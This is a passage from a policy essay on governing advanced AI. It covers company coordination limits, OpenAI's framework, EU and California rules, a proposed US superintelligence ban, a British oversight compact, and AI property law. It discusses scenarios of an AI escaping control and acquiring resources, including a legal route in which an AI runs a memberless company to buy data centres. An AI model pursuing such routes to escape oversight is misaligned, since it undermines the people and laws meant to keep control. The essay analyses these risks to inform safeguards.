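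Joliot's refusal in 1939 shows the other difficulty, which is that one participant can undermine an agreement by refusing to go along. If six companies each had a 90% chance of keeping to a limit, and they decided independently, the chance that all six would do so is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, since a company that sees a rival break the limit is likely to follow. The proposal would therefore need a way for companies to check on each other and a penalty for breaking the limit, which probably means involving governments.

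### Laws and bills

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a critical level of risk until it has specified suitable safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) notes that this promise is voluntary, but that the EU's AI Act now requires frontier developers to have such a policy. The Act's code of practice lists loss of control among the risks they should assess and reduce. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including some losses of control. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit the EU and California rules.

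These laws make it harder for a company to hide or ignore a problem. But they leave the company to judge much of its own risk, and a report filed after an incident helps only if people can still respond.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause advanced AI development, and create a government department for AI. A ban that worked would prevent the scenario before a system could acquire any resources. But the bill would have to define those traits well, and an article in the magazine *Reason* objects that it would criminalise some AI that already exists. It also would not bind developers in other countries. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so its supporters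 would have to reintroduce it. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Such an agreement could help countries learn of an AI's escape in time to help contain it. It would do less to prevent an escape unless countries also agreed on what developers must not build and how inspectors would detect violations.

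AI systems generally cannot own property, and Idaho and Utah have made this explicit by refusing them legal personhood. Such laws rule out the property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose and stop a system from buying land or data centres in its own name.

Laws that bar an AI system from owning assets do not stop it from running a company that buys them. The company is the legal owner, and its human directors might approve whatever the system recommends. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write its rules so that software makes the decisions, and leave it with no human members. To prevent this, a law would have to cover who controls a company's assets as well as who owns them, for example by requiring the company to have a person who understands its major purchases and can refuse them.
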